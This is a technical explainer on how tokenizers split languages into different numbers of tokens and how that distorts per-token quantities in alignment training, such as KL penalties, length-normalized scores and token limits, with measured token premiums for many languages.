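# How Tokenizer Differences Across Languages Distort Per-Token Alignment Penalties

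## Background: tokens, languages and alignment training

A large language model predicts text one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word, a single character or a byte. A fixed procedure called the tokenizer splits all text into tokens before the model processes it. The same sentence can take several times as many tokens in one language as in another.

In alignment training, developers take a model that can already continue text and train it to behave more as people want, such as by answering questions, following instructions and declining dangerous requests. Much of the calculation in this stage uses tokens as its unit. Depending on the method, it adds up penalties token by token, divides a score by the number of tokens, or cuts a response off after a set number of them. Training may therefore affect a language differently if that language needs more tokens for the same content.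 Whether it does depends on how tokenizers split text and what the training method computes.

### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

Most current tokenizers are based on byte-pair encoding, which began as a data-compression technique. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it for translation systems in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. These systems had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words at the time and handled other words badly.

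The procedure splits every word in a body of training text into characters and adds a marker for the end of the word. It then repeatedly counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols and joins the most frequent pair into one new symbol wherever it occurs. Each round adds one entry to the vocabulary, and the developer only has to choose the number of rounds. To split a new text into tokens, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the joins it has learned in the same order.

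Sennrich and colleagues give a short program with a toy corpus in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The program repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols, without regard to grammar. It first joins "e" and "s", which occur together nine times. Two more joins extend this to "est" plus the end-of-word marker, and the next two build "low". When the program stops after ten joins, "newest" and "low" are single tokens. "Widest" still takes three tokens (wi, d, and est with the end marker), and "lower", the rarest of the four words, takes four (low, e, r and the end marker).

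The same thing happens on a larger scale when one vocabulary covers many languages. The number of entries is limited to 100,277 in the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 200,019 in the one for GPT-4o. If most of the training text is English, most of the frequent pairs are English too, so English words merge into whole tokens while words from languages that are rarer in that text stay in fragments.

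Many tokenizers start from bytes instead of characters so that they can represent any string, which puts some scripts at a further disadvantage. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic or Arabic letter two, and a Chinese or Japanese character three. A tokenizer may therefore need several joins to form a single character in a rare script. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) reports that the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splits the four-letter Bulgarian word for "why" into six tokens but has a single token for "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint", a string left over from scraped web pages. In GPT-4's tokenizer, one of the words for "you" in Shan, a language of Myanmar, takes nine tokens, while the English word takes one.

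Rarity is a large part of the explanation but not all of it, so equal training data would not by itself equalize token counts across languages. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on a single language, covering 97 languages. Even with the same amount of training text and the same vocabulary size, the languages differed widely in how many tokens they needed for the same content. Most tokenizers do not join text across a space, and languages differ in how many spaces they use to express the same thing. The proportion of spaces explained about 16 per cent of the variance in token counts.

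### Fertility and token premium

The older measure of how finely a tokenizer splits a language is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. Its minimum is 1, which a tokenizer reaches when its vocabulary contains every word in the text. In *How Good is Your Tokenizer?*, Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020) computed fertility for multilingual BERT, an early model covering 104 languages. They found the lowest value for English and attributed this to the amount of English in the model's training data and the simplicity of English word forms. *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training* (2023) compared English-only with multilingual tokenizers. The English-only ones had far higher fertility on other languages, while the multilingual ones were only slightly worse on English.

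Arnett and colleagues decline to use fertility because linguists have no generally accepted definition of a word. Splitting at spaces works fairly well for English, though "ice cream" behaves like one word and contains a space. Chinese does not put spaces between words, so a separate program has to divide the text into words before fertility can be computed, and the result depends on that program. If one program divides a ten-token sentence into five words and another divides it into eight, the fertility is 2.0 with the first and 1.25 with the second, even though the tokens are the same.

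This makes published comparisons hard to interpret. In *Beyond Fertility*, Nayeem, Alqahtani and colleagues (2025) measured fertility, the number of tokens per word, for English, French, Spanish and Chinese on six tokenizers. Chinese had the highest fertility, at 1.82 to 2.40, compared with 1.22 to 1.27 for English. They attribute this to the Chinese script and its lack of word boundaries, and note that fertility cannot distinguish splits the language requires from splits that reflect a badly allocated vocabulary.

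A cleaner measure leaves words out. The token premium, written $P$, is the number of tokens a text needs in one language divided by the number the same text needs in English. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, compute it over a set of translated sentences as

$$P_L = \frac{\sum_i T(x_i^{L})}{\sum_i T(x_i^{\mathrm{en}})},$$

where $x_i^{L}$ and $x_i^{\mathrm{en}}$ are the same sentence in language $L$ and in English, and $T$ counts tokens. On GPT-4o's tokenizer they find 1.57 for Hindi and 5.01 for Odia. The figure belongs to a language and a tokenizer together, and it moves with the English count in the denominator. Sarvam-1, a tokenizer built for Indian languages, needs 17 per cent more tokens for English than GPT-4o's does, which makes its premiums for other languages look better than they are.

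The literature does not use the term uniformly. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, defines the premium as one fertility divided by another, which brings the word counts back in:

$$\frac{\text{fertility}_L}{\text{fertility}_{\mathrm{en}}} = P_L \times \frac{\text{words in English}}{\text{words in } L}.$$

The ratio of token counts and the ratio of fertilities agree only if both languages use the same number of words for the same content. Arnett and colleagues give the example of Inuktitut, spoken in Arctic Canada, which has a single word meaning "They wanted to catch a walrus". Suppose a tokenizer needs 14 tokens for that word and 7 for the six English words. The token premium is then 2, but the ratio of fertilities is 12. Somide acknowledges the problem for languages with long compound word forms and for the Ethiopic script, and also reports characters per token and bytes per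 token. For alignment penalties, the ratio of token counts is the relevant one, because the penalties are computed over tokens, not words.

### The probability of a response

A model never assigns a probability to a whole response in one go. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

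$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the model and $y_{<t}$ for everything before token $t$. Products of hundreds of numbers below one become unmanageably small, so in practice everyone works with logarithms, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token with probability 0.5 contributes about −0.69 nats, and a token with probability 1 contributes zero.

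Each token adds one term to the sum of log-probabilities, but more terms do not necessarily make the sum larger in magnitude. Suppose a model gives a word probability 0.1 when the word is a single token, which is a log-probability of −2.30 nats. Another tokenizer splits the word into three tokens, and a model using it gives them probabilities 0.2, 0.625 and 0.8. Their product is also 0.1, so the sum is still −2.30, but the average per token has changed from −2.30 to −0.77. The sum can stay the same because later pieces of a word are often easy to guess from the earlier ones, but this is not guaranteed. Two models trained with different tokenizers may give the same word different probabilities, and a sentence and its translation are different strings, so their probabilities may differ too.

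### Alignment training in outline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates what this training changes by comparing how two models continue the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that has only been trained to predict web text, gives the right name and then continues with fragments of web pages, including a note on plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences and stops.

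The classic recipe for alignment training is the one used for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Developers first fine-tune the model on around 10,000 examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developers use these preferences to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses. They usually assume that the probability of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Finally, the developers train the language model to write responses that score highly. For mathematics or code, where a program can check the answer, the checker can replace the reward model. In either case, the standard set-up gives one number, $r(x, y)$, for the complete response.

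The model in training goes by the name of policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The actions here are tokens. Next to it the developers keep a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, because the reward is only a stand-in for what people want. Pushed hard enough, a policy finds responses that score well and are bad. The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference, and the objective, as Lambert and also Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, present it, is in essence

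$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses the policy writes. The second is the KL penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

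The KL divergence between the policy and the reference is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted per nat. At $\beta = 0.05$, a response whose log-probability is 20 nats higher under the policy than under the reference loses one point of reward. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference to increase its reward. Practitioners call the amount of divergence they allow a "KL budget".

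Lambert writes that ordinary fine-tuning updates the model token by token, while learning from preferences works on the response as a whole. The reward does apply to the whole response, but both log-probabilities in the penalty are sums over tokens. Shen and colleagues note that implementations compute the penalty from the tokens of sampled responses, one log-ratio at a time. The objective therefore balances one reward per response against a penalty that training software computes by adding one term per token.

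### Reinforcement learning and direct preference training

Two families of methods follow from this objective. Reinforcement learning samples responses from the policy, scores them and adjusts the policy based on the scores. In PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), long the standard method, the size and direction of the adjustment depend on the advantage, which measures how much better a response turned out than a baseline. PPO trains an additional network, the critic, to estimate that baseline at every token. It also compares each token's current probability with its probability when the response was sampled. Once the ratio between them has moved too far in the favoured direction, clipping removes the incentive to push it further. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which became prominent with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, has no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same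 prompt, compares each response's score with the group's average, and applies the resulting advantage equally to every token of the response.

The other family trains directly on preference pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. DPO relies on the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows how this solution can be rearranged to express a response's reward through the ratio between its probability under the best policy and under the reference policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The resulting loss raises the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, with the KL constraint built in through the reference policy. SimPO (Simple Preference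 Optimization), a later variant, drops the reference policy and scores a response by its average log-probability per token.

Developers often use both families on the same model. The open Tülu 3 recipe, for example, starts with fine-tuning, then uses about a million preference pairs, and ends with reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Several token-counting rules may therefore apply to a model's Hindi or Odia text, and their distortions may not all run in the same direction. Splitting text into more tokens adds terms to a log-probability, increases the divisor in an average, creates more ratios for clipping to act on, and brings the text closer to a length limit. Some of these effects may cancel, as with the word split into three tokens, but others will not.

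The outcome that matters is alignment strength, meaning how far training has moved a model's behaviour in a language toward what its developers intended, compared across languages on the same content. Which quantities in alignment training change when a tokenizer splits the same content into more tokens, and do those changes affect how well the model is aligned in different languages?

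## How many more tokens some languages need

The size of the gap depends on the tokenizer as much as on the language. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) measured premiums on NTREX-128, which contains 1,997 English news sentences with professional translations. The table gives the results for ten languages on four tokenizers. These are o200k, which OpenAI uses for GPT-4o and the GPT-5 models; DeepSeek's tokenizer, whose vocabulary has stayed the same from V3 to V4; the tokenizer Google uses for both Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0; and Mistral's Tekken.

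| Language | o200k | DeepSeek V3/V4 | Gemma 3 | Tekken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.26 | 1.43 | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| German | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| French | 1.36 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.70 | 1.52 | 1.30 |
| Basque | 1.61 | 1.75 | 1.67 | 1.54 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.73 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
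| Tahitian | 2.08 | 2.36 | 2.22 | 2.27 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

Across all 124 translations, the median premium lies between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer.

The rows for languages in Latin script barely change from one column to the next. Wolof, a language of Senegal, stays between 1.62 and 1.75. Hindi more than doubles between Gemma 3 and DeepSeek, and reaches 4.56 on Qwen3, Alibaba's tokenizer. Khmer varies almost sixfold. Arimbur and colleagues found the same contrast within India: across the nine tokenizers they tried, Mizo, which uses Latin letters, ranges only from 1.78 to 2.06, while Odia, which has its own script, ranges from 1.43 to 12.93. This is probably because a tokenizer whose developers ignored Mizo can still build it from thousands of Latin letter sequences, whereas one whose developers ignored Odia has little besides single bytes to use.

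For widely written languages, the figures change little from one text to another. Hindi's figure on o200k is 1.57 on FLORES-200, a set of 2,009 sentences professionally translated into about 200 languages, and 1.53 on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) used for 31 languages. Figures for some West African languages vary much more. Câmara gets 3.14 for Yoruba on o200k but quotes 2.37 from *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), which used programming lessons. For Nigerian Pidgin, Câmara gets 2.13 on the Declaration, whereas Somide gets 1.03 on news. Somide's figure is a ratio of tokens per word, but differences in word count could hardly explain a twofold gap. The Declaration is short, so one translator's spelling may strongly affect the figure.

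The premium also depends on subject matter. Câmara finds a premium of 1.70 for Chinese on GPT-4's tokenizer. On the same tokenizer, *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (2026) finds that Chinese descriptions of 23 software problems use only 15 per cent more tokens than the English versions, perhaps because code and function names are the same in both.

### What has narrowed since 2023

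Petrov and colleagues (2023) reported that the same text could take up to about fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on FLORES-200, ChatGPT's tokenizer needed up to five times as many tokens for languages with a script of their own, such as Telugu and Georgian, as for languages in Latin script. ChatGPT could then handle 4,096 tokens at a time, so most of the Telugu and Amharic articles in a summarization test left no room in the prompt for even one worked example.

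Premiums in the middle of the range have since fallen substantially. OpenAI doubled its tokenizer's vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and in Arimbur and colleagues' counts the premium fell from 4.78 to 1.57 for Hindi, from 8.32 to 1.94 for Telugu and from 8.94 to 1.95 for Malayalam. The median over 25 Indian language and script pairs fell from 4.98 to 1.82. Amharic improved later, with Google's Gemma 4 tokenizer, on which Somide's ratio for it is 2.47, compared with 7.36 on GPT-4o's o200k. Changing the tokenizer doesn't change the word counts, so Amharic's token premium must also have fallen to about a third.

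Some languages still need many times more tokens than English. The ratio for Santali, written in the Ol Chiki script, rose slightly from 12.76 with GPT-4 to 13.72 with GPT-4o. Current Mistral models need 14 times as many tokens for Khmer as for English, and *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a premium of 19 for Shan.

Larger vocabularies explain only part of the improvement, because it also matters which languages the entries cover. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) compares how tokenizers split Ukrainian legal terms. The word for "responsibility" takes four tokens with Llama 3.3's tokenizer and eight with DeepSeek V3's, though both have about 128,000 entries. It takes nine with Qwen3's, which has 151,000. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) found that Gemma 3, with 262,000 entries, averages 4.30 bytes per token across languages,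 hardly more than the 4.25 for OpenAI's gpt-oss, which has 200,000. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with 164,000 entries, averages only 3.19 because so much of its vocabulary is Chinese.

A wider sample of models does not support the conclusion in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* that commercial providers invest more than open-model developers in languages other than English. The paper draws this conclusion from Bengali, which has a premium of 1.56 on GPT-4o and about 4.5 on Qwen2.5 and Mistral. But OpenAI's open gpt-oss models use the same text vocabulary as GPT-4o, and Gemma 3, also open, has the lowest Hindi premium in the table above.

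### What a ratio to English can hide

Sarvam-1's tokenizer encodes English inefficiently, which makes its premiums for other languages look smaller. To correct for this, Arimbur and colleagues also divide every count by GPT-4o's English total, which raises Sarvam-1's premium for Marathi from 1.07 to 1.25.

Serval measured the tokenizer of the fifth-generation Claude models through Anthropic's token-counting service and found a premium of 1.45 for French, lower than DeepSeek's 1.55. But Claude's tokenizer splits all text into smaller pieces. It produces 84,000 tokens for the English news sentences, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 for the other tokenizers, and 122,000 for the French ones, compared with a little over 80,000 for DeepSeek. The ratio is useful for comparing French with English within one model, but a fixed token limit on responses applies to the absolute count, so the Claude tokenizer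 leaves less room in both languages.

Multipliers based on characters instead of translated sentences need even more care. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages, divided the characters in 100 test sentences per language by the tokens each model's provider reported. Chinese, Japanese and Korean took roughly 2.5 to 4.7 times as many tokens per character as English, while Serval's premium for Chinese lies between 0.95 and 1.40. The two results are compatible because a Chinese character carries more content than a Latin letter, so the same message needs far fewer characters. Burkert and colleagues point this out and add that their sentences are not translations of one another. They put more trust in comparisons between tokenizers on a single language, where they find that Khmer can take about six times as many tokens with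 one provider as with another. That agrees well with the Khmer row in Serval's counts.

A low token count can also be an error. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* reports that T5, an older Google model trained on four European languages, tokenizes Chinese five times more efficiently than English, and suggests that its vocabulary must have started with many Chinese characters. Câmara describes a likelier cause, which is that some tokenizers replace any stretch of text they cannot represent with a single "unknown" token, which lowers the count by discarding the content. Tokenizers that can fall back on bytes do not have this problem.

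### Where the gap comes from

A language's share of the tokenizer's training text has a large effect, which Serval isolated for French and English. He trained tokenizers with 50,000 entries on 48 megabytes of European Parliament proceedings, varying only the proportion of the two languages. The French premium was about 1.82 with no French in the training text and 1.17 with a quarter French. Raising the French share from a quarter to three quarters reduced French tokens by only another 2.3 per cent and increased English tokens by 3.8 per cent. At the highest French share, the premium fell to about 0.75, mostly because English text needed so many more tokens.

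Equal shares of training data do not produce equal token counts. Ahia and colleagues trained tokenizers on translations of the same text, with one language per script, and token counts still differed between scripts at every vocabulary size they tried, up to 50,000. Arnett and colleagues trained a separate tokenizer for each language on 300 megabytes of text, so languages did not compete for vocabulary entries, but token counts still differed between languages.

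Arnett and colleagues then tested possible causes. Because 300 megabytes hold less content in a script that uses more bytes per character, they enlarged the training sets to compensate, but this made no detectable difference. The best single predictor of a language's token count was the share of its tokenizer's vocabulary that appeared in the test sentences, which explained 24 per cent of the variance. This might suggest that some languages had worse training text, so they retrained tokenizers for seven of the worst-off languages on text translated to or from English. The counts changed by about 1 per cent, so the correlation, though real, did not lead to a useful remedy. Together, vocabulary share, the proportion of spaces and the average token length explained only 30 per cent of the variance.

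Two changes narrowed the gap. The first was to choose a separate vocabulary size for each language. Arnett and colleagues fitted a curve for each language relating vocabulary size to token count, used it to find the size at which the language should reach a common target of 56,000 tokens, and trained new tokenizers at those sizes. The variance between languages fell sharply, with a ratio of variances of 0.15 in their test. Giving every language the same larger vocabulary lowers all the counts but leaves the spread between them about as wide as before.

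The other change lets the tokenizer join text across spaces, so that a frequent phrase such as "of the" can become one token. Both the average token count and the variance fell at every vocabulary size tested, but languages that use more spaces still had a measurable disadvantage at all sizes but one. After both changes, the length of a language's translations and the number of bytes its characters take still predicted its token count.

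Each of these tokenizers served only one language. In a shared vocabulary of fixed size, adding entries for Khmer means removing other entries, which complicates fixing the problem by redesigning the tokenizer.

### Script, training data and premium are different things

The premium splits into three factors. Write $C$ for the number of characters in a text, $b$ for its bytes per character and $k$ for the average number of bytes the tokenizer fits into one token. Then

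$$P_L = \frac{C_L}{C_{\mathrm{en}}} \times \frac{b_L}{b_{\mathrm{en}}} \times \frac{k_{\mathrm{en}}}{k_L}.$$

The length of a text in characters depends on the language and the translator, the number of bytes per character depends on UTF-8, and the number of tokens per byte depends on the merges the tokenizer has learned. The first two factors determine how many bytes a translation takes relative to English, which for Shan is 3.94 times as many. Suppose a tokenizer averages 4.8 bytes per token in English but encodes Shan one byte at a time. Shan then needs 3.94 × 4.8, or about 19, times as many tokens as English, which matches the premium that *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* reports. In this example, text length and encoding account for a factor of about four, and the missing vocabulary accounts for the remaining factor of 4.8.

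The factors can also offset each other. Chinese characters take three bytes each, but Chinese needs so few characters, and DeepSeek's vocabulary covers them so well, that the premium falls below 1.

Rewriting a language in Latin letters changes its bytes per character but not its words. Arimbur and colleagues compared about 10,000 Wikipedia strings in each of 12 South Asian languages with versions that native speakers had typed in Latin letters. On GPT-4's tokenizer, the Latin version needed between a quarter and about half as many tokens as the original. On GPT-4o's, the two versions needed similar numbers of tokens for most languages. On the newer Sarvam tokenizers, which have many entries for Indian scripts, the Latin version needed 9 to 37 per cent more tokens in ten of the eleven Indian languages. The reduction in bytes was the same for every tokenizer, so the vocabulary must account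 for the reversal.

A language's premium also doesn't indicate how much text in that language a model was trained on. On o200k, Hindi, Basque and Wolof have nearly the same premium, 1.61 or 1.62, though Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, Basque has fewer than one million, and Somide describes Wolof as having minimal training data. According to Burkert and colleagues, German makes up 5.98 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, and Arabic makes up 0.65 per cent. Their premiums on Tekken are 1.29 and 1.30. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Yoruba, which uses Latin letters with added marks, has the highest premium on GPT-4o, ahead of Bengali, Tamil and Arabic.

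Still, the three properties often occur together, because many languages with their own script also have little text online. Khmer letters take three bytes each, the language makes up about 0.009 per cent of Common Crawl, and its premium is among the highest in Serval's counts. If a model behaves worse in Khmer than in English, any of the three could be responsible, and comparing only those two languages cannot separate their effects.

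### A premium of 3 as an example

A premium of $P = 3$, at which a 200-token English reply takes 600 tokens in the other language, is convenient for worked examples. Some measured premiums are close to this. On the vocabulary that DeepSeek V3 and V4 share, Arimbur and colleagues find 3.00 for Marathi and 3.07 for Tamil. On o200k, Meitei in Bengali script has a premium of 3.07, and Khmer has 3.24 in Serval's counts. A premium of 3 is high, since the typical language in NTREX-128 is nearer 2, but it is not extreme. For Khmer on Tekken, a calculation with $P = 3$ would understate the difference almost fivefold.

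## The KL penalty: sums, averages and the number of tokens

At a premium of 3, an answer that takes 100 tokens in English takes 300 in the other language, so its KL penalty has three times as many terms. Whether the penalty is also three times as large depends on the size of the terms and on whether the training software sums or averages them.

### Why finer cuts leave the sum unchanged

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the log-ratio between the policy and the reference is one too:

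$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over the responses the policy writes. Now hold the prompt and the first $t-1$ tokens fixed. The policy draws token $t$ from its own next-token distribution, so the average of term $t$ is, by definition, the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that point. Averaging over everything the policy might have written earlier, and adding up the steps, gives the chain rule:

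$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Tang and Munos (2025) use the same identity in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) proves the identity and adds that it holds exactly for responses of varying length if the end-of-response marker counts as a token.

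The left-hand side depends only on the probabilities of complete responses. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) defines the divergence over all strings of symbols from some alphabet, and the definition works equally well for words, word pieces or single characters. If every string has exactly one segmentation, each possible token sequence corresponds to one string, and each model assigns the sequence the same probability as the string it represents. The divergence is therefore the same however finely the tokenizer splits the text.

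Suppose the reference model gives the word from the earlier example a probability of 0.1, either as one token or as three with probabilities 0.2, 0.625 and 0.8, and training raises the word's probability to 0.2. If the word is one token, its log-ratio is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If it is three, the policy might give them probabilities of 0.4, 0.625 and 0.8, which makes the first log-ratio 0.69 and the two extra terms 0. Training could also have raised the probabilities of the later tokens, but the first would then have risen less, because the product still has to be 0.2.

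*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when rare words are split into more pieces, they "get higher total KL penalty". The chain rule does not support this as a general claim. The same passage says that a model makes a real choice only at the first piece of a word and that the later pieces are largely deterministic, in which case they add almost nothing to the penalty.

However, the derivation covers only one pair of models and the same strings tokenized in two ways. Retraining a model or translating the text may change the probabilities and therefore the total divergence, but a different number of terms does not by itself change the total.

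### Strings with several segmentations

A tokenizer cuts each string in one standard way, but a model writes tokens, and it can spell out a word through an unusual sequence of pieces. The divergence over token sequences then has two parts. One is the divergence over strings. The other is the average divergence between the ways the two models segment a given string:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{tokens}} = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{strings}} + \mathbb{E}_{\text{string} \sim \pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{segmentation given the string})\big].$$

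The second part cannot be negative, so $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{strings}} \le \mathrm{KL}_{\text{tokens}}$. This is a case of the data processing inequality, which *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states alongside the chain rule. Training software computes the KL divergence over tokens, so it can penalize the policy for changing how it splits words into tokens, even though readers can't see that change in the text.

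Using only the standard segmentation probably distorts the KL penalty very little. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023) compared the probability that language models give a text under its standard segmentation with an estimate over all segmentations. The standard segmentation overstated the text's negative log-probability by 1.3 per cent for Basque, 1 per cent for Urdu and 2 per cent for transcribed speech. If a text's negative log-probability is 300 nats, a 1 per cent error is 3 nats, which would matter next to a KL of 12. But the penalty is a difference between two models, and the policy starts as a copy of the reference, so most of the error should cancel.

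*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) covers a related case, in which the training text always uses the standard tokenization. Restricting a model to that tokenization reduces the KL divergence from the training distribution to the model by exactly $-\log Z$ nats, where $Z$ is the probability the unrestricted model gives to standard token sequences. At $Z = 0.99$, the reduction is 0.01 nats. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) notes that a smaller divergence over tokens does not guarantee a smaller one over strings.

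It is also not obvious that high-premium languages are affected more here. A text can be tokenized in more than one way only if the vocabulary contains merged tokens that match parts of it, and a script that the tokenizer covers mostly with single bytes has few such tokens.

### Equal total shift or equal drift per token

Suppose an answer takes 100 tokens in English and 300 in another language, and training moves the policy by 12 nats on the whole answer in each. The sums are equal, but the average per token is 0.12 nats in English and 0.04 in the other language. If training instead moves the policy by an average of 0.04 nats per token in both languages, the averages are equal, but the sum is 4 nats in English and 12 in the other language.

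| Assumption | Penalty | English, 100 tokens | Translation, 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal total shift | Sum | 12 | 12 |
| Equal total shift | Average | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Equal drift per token | Sum | 4 | 12 |
| Equal drift per token | Average | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With $\beta = 0.05$, a summed penalty of 12 nats lowers the reward by 0.6 points. A developer who averages the penalty over tokens has to set the coefficient to 5 to get the same reduction in English. If the translation has the same total shift, its reward then falls by only 0.2 points. The averaged penalty is too weak for the high-premium language by a factor of 3, which equals the premium.

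If drift per token is equal, the summed penalty at $\beta = 0.05$ is 0.2 points in English and 0.6 in the translation. The larger penalty is correct in one sense, because the distribution over complete responses has moved three times as far. But if the drift is a by-product of training and reflects no greater change in what the model says than in English, the penalty is too strong. It then keeps the model closer to its old behaviour in that language, which weakens alignment.

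The solution to the KL-penalized objective helps to separate the two cases. With a summed penalty, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

and the number of tokens appears nowhere in it. Averaging the penalty over a fixed length $T$ has the same effect as replacing $\beta$ with $\beta/T$. Take two answers whose rewards differ by 0.1. At an effective $\beta$ of 0.05, the best policy multiplies the odds in favour of the better answer by $e^{2}$, or about 7. In the 300-token language, the coefficient of 5 works out at an effective $\beta$ of 0.017, and the factor becomes $e^{6}$, about 400. A flaw in the reward model that training would exploit mildly in English could dominate the model's answers in the other language.

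The ideal solution of the summed objective does not depend on token counts, so a drift that grows with the number of tokens would have to come from the training process. All languages share the model's parameters, so an update aimed at one behaviour also changes next-token probabilities elsewhere.

In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide a reasoning model's output into long stretches of problem-solving and short decisions to stop or try again. They argue that a summed penalty grows with the length of a stretch but not of a decision, so it restrains solving much more than deciding. They infer this growth from the number of terms, which is not enough because hundreds of terms close to zero can add up to less than one large term.

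### How training spreads its changes over tokens

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, measured the size of the terms for reinforcement learning on mathematics. It compared the next-token distributions of each trained model and its untrained base at every position in the trained model's responses, the same positions that a KL penalty would cover. The measure was Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that cannot exceed 0.69 nats. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, more than 83 per cent of positions showed almost no divergence in a model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty. In a second model, SimpleRL, the figure was above 98 per cent.

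The positions that barely moved were mostly ones where the base model was already confident of the next token. The few that did move had a large effect on accuracy. When the team generated text with the base model but replaced a small fraction of its tokens with ones chosen by the trained model, accuracy rose progressively towards the trained model's level. The reverse substitution lowered the trained model's accuracy to the base model's level.

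This favours equal total shift. When a word is split into many tokens, the model is typically confident about the later ones. Reinforcement learning should therefore change its predictions little at most of those positions, and the extra tokens of a high-premium language should add little to the sum. This is an inference, because the team did not compare languages or examine word pieces separately. A model that is weak in Khmer may also be less sure how a Khmer word continues than how an English one does.

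In the same measurements, supervised fine-tuning shifted many more token positions, and these were spread across the whole response. Equal drift per token is a better approximation for it, though ordinary fine-tuning has no KL penalty that tokenizer differences could distort.

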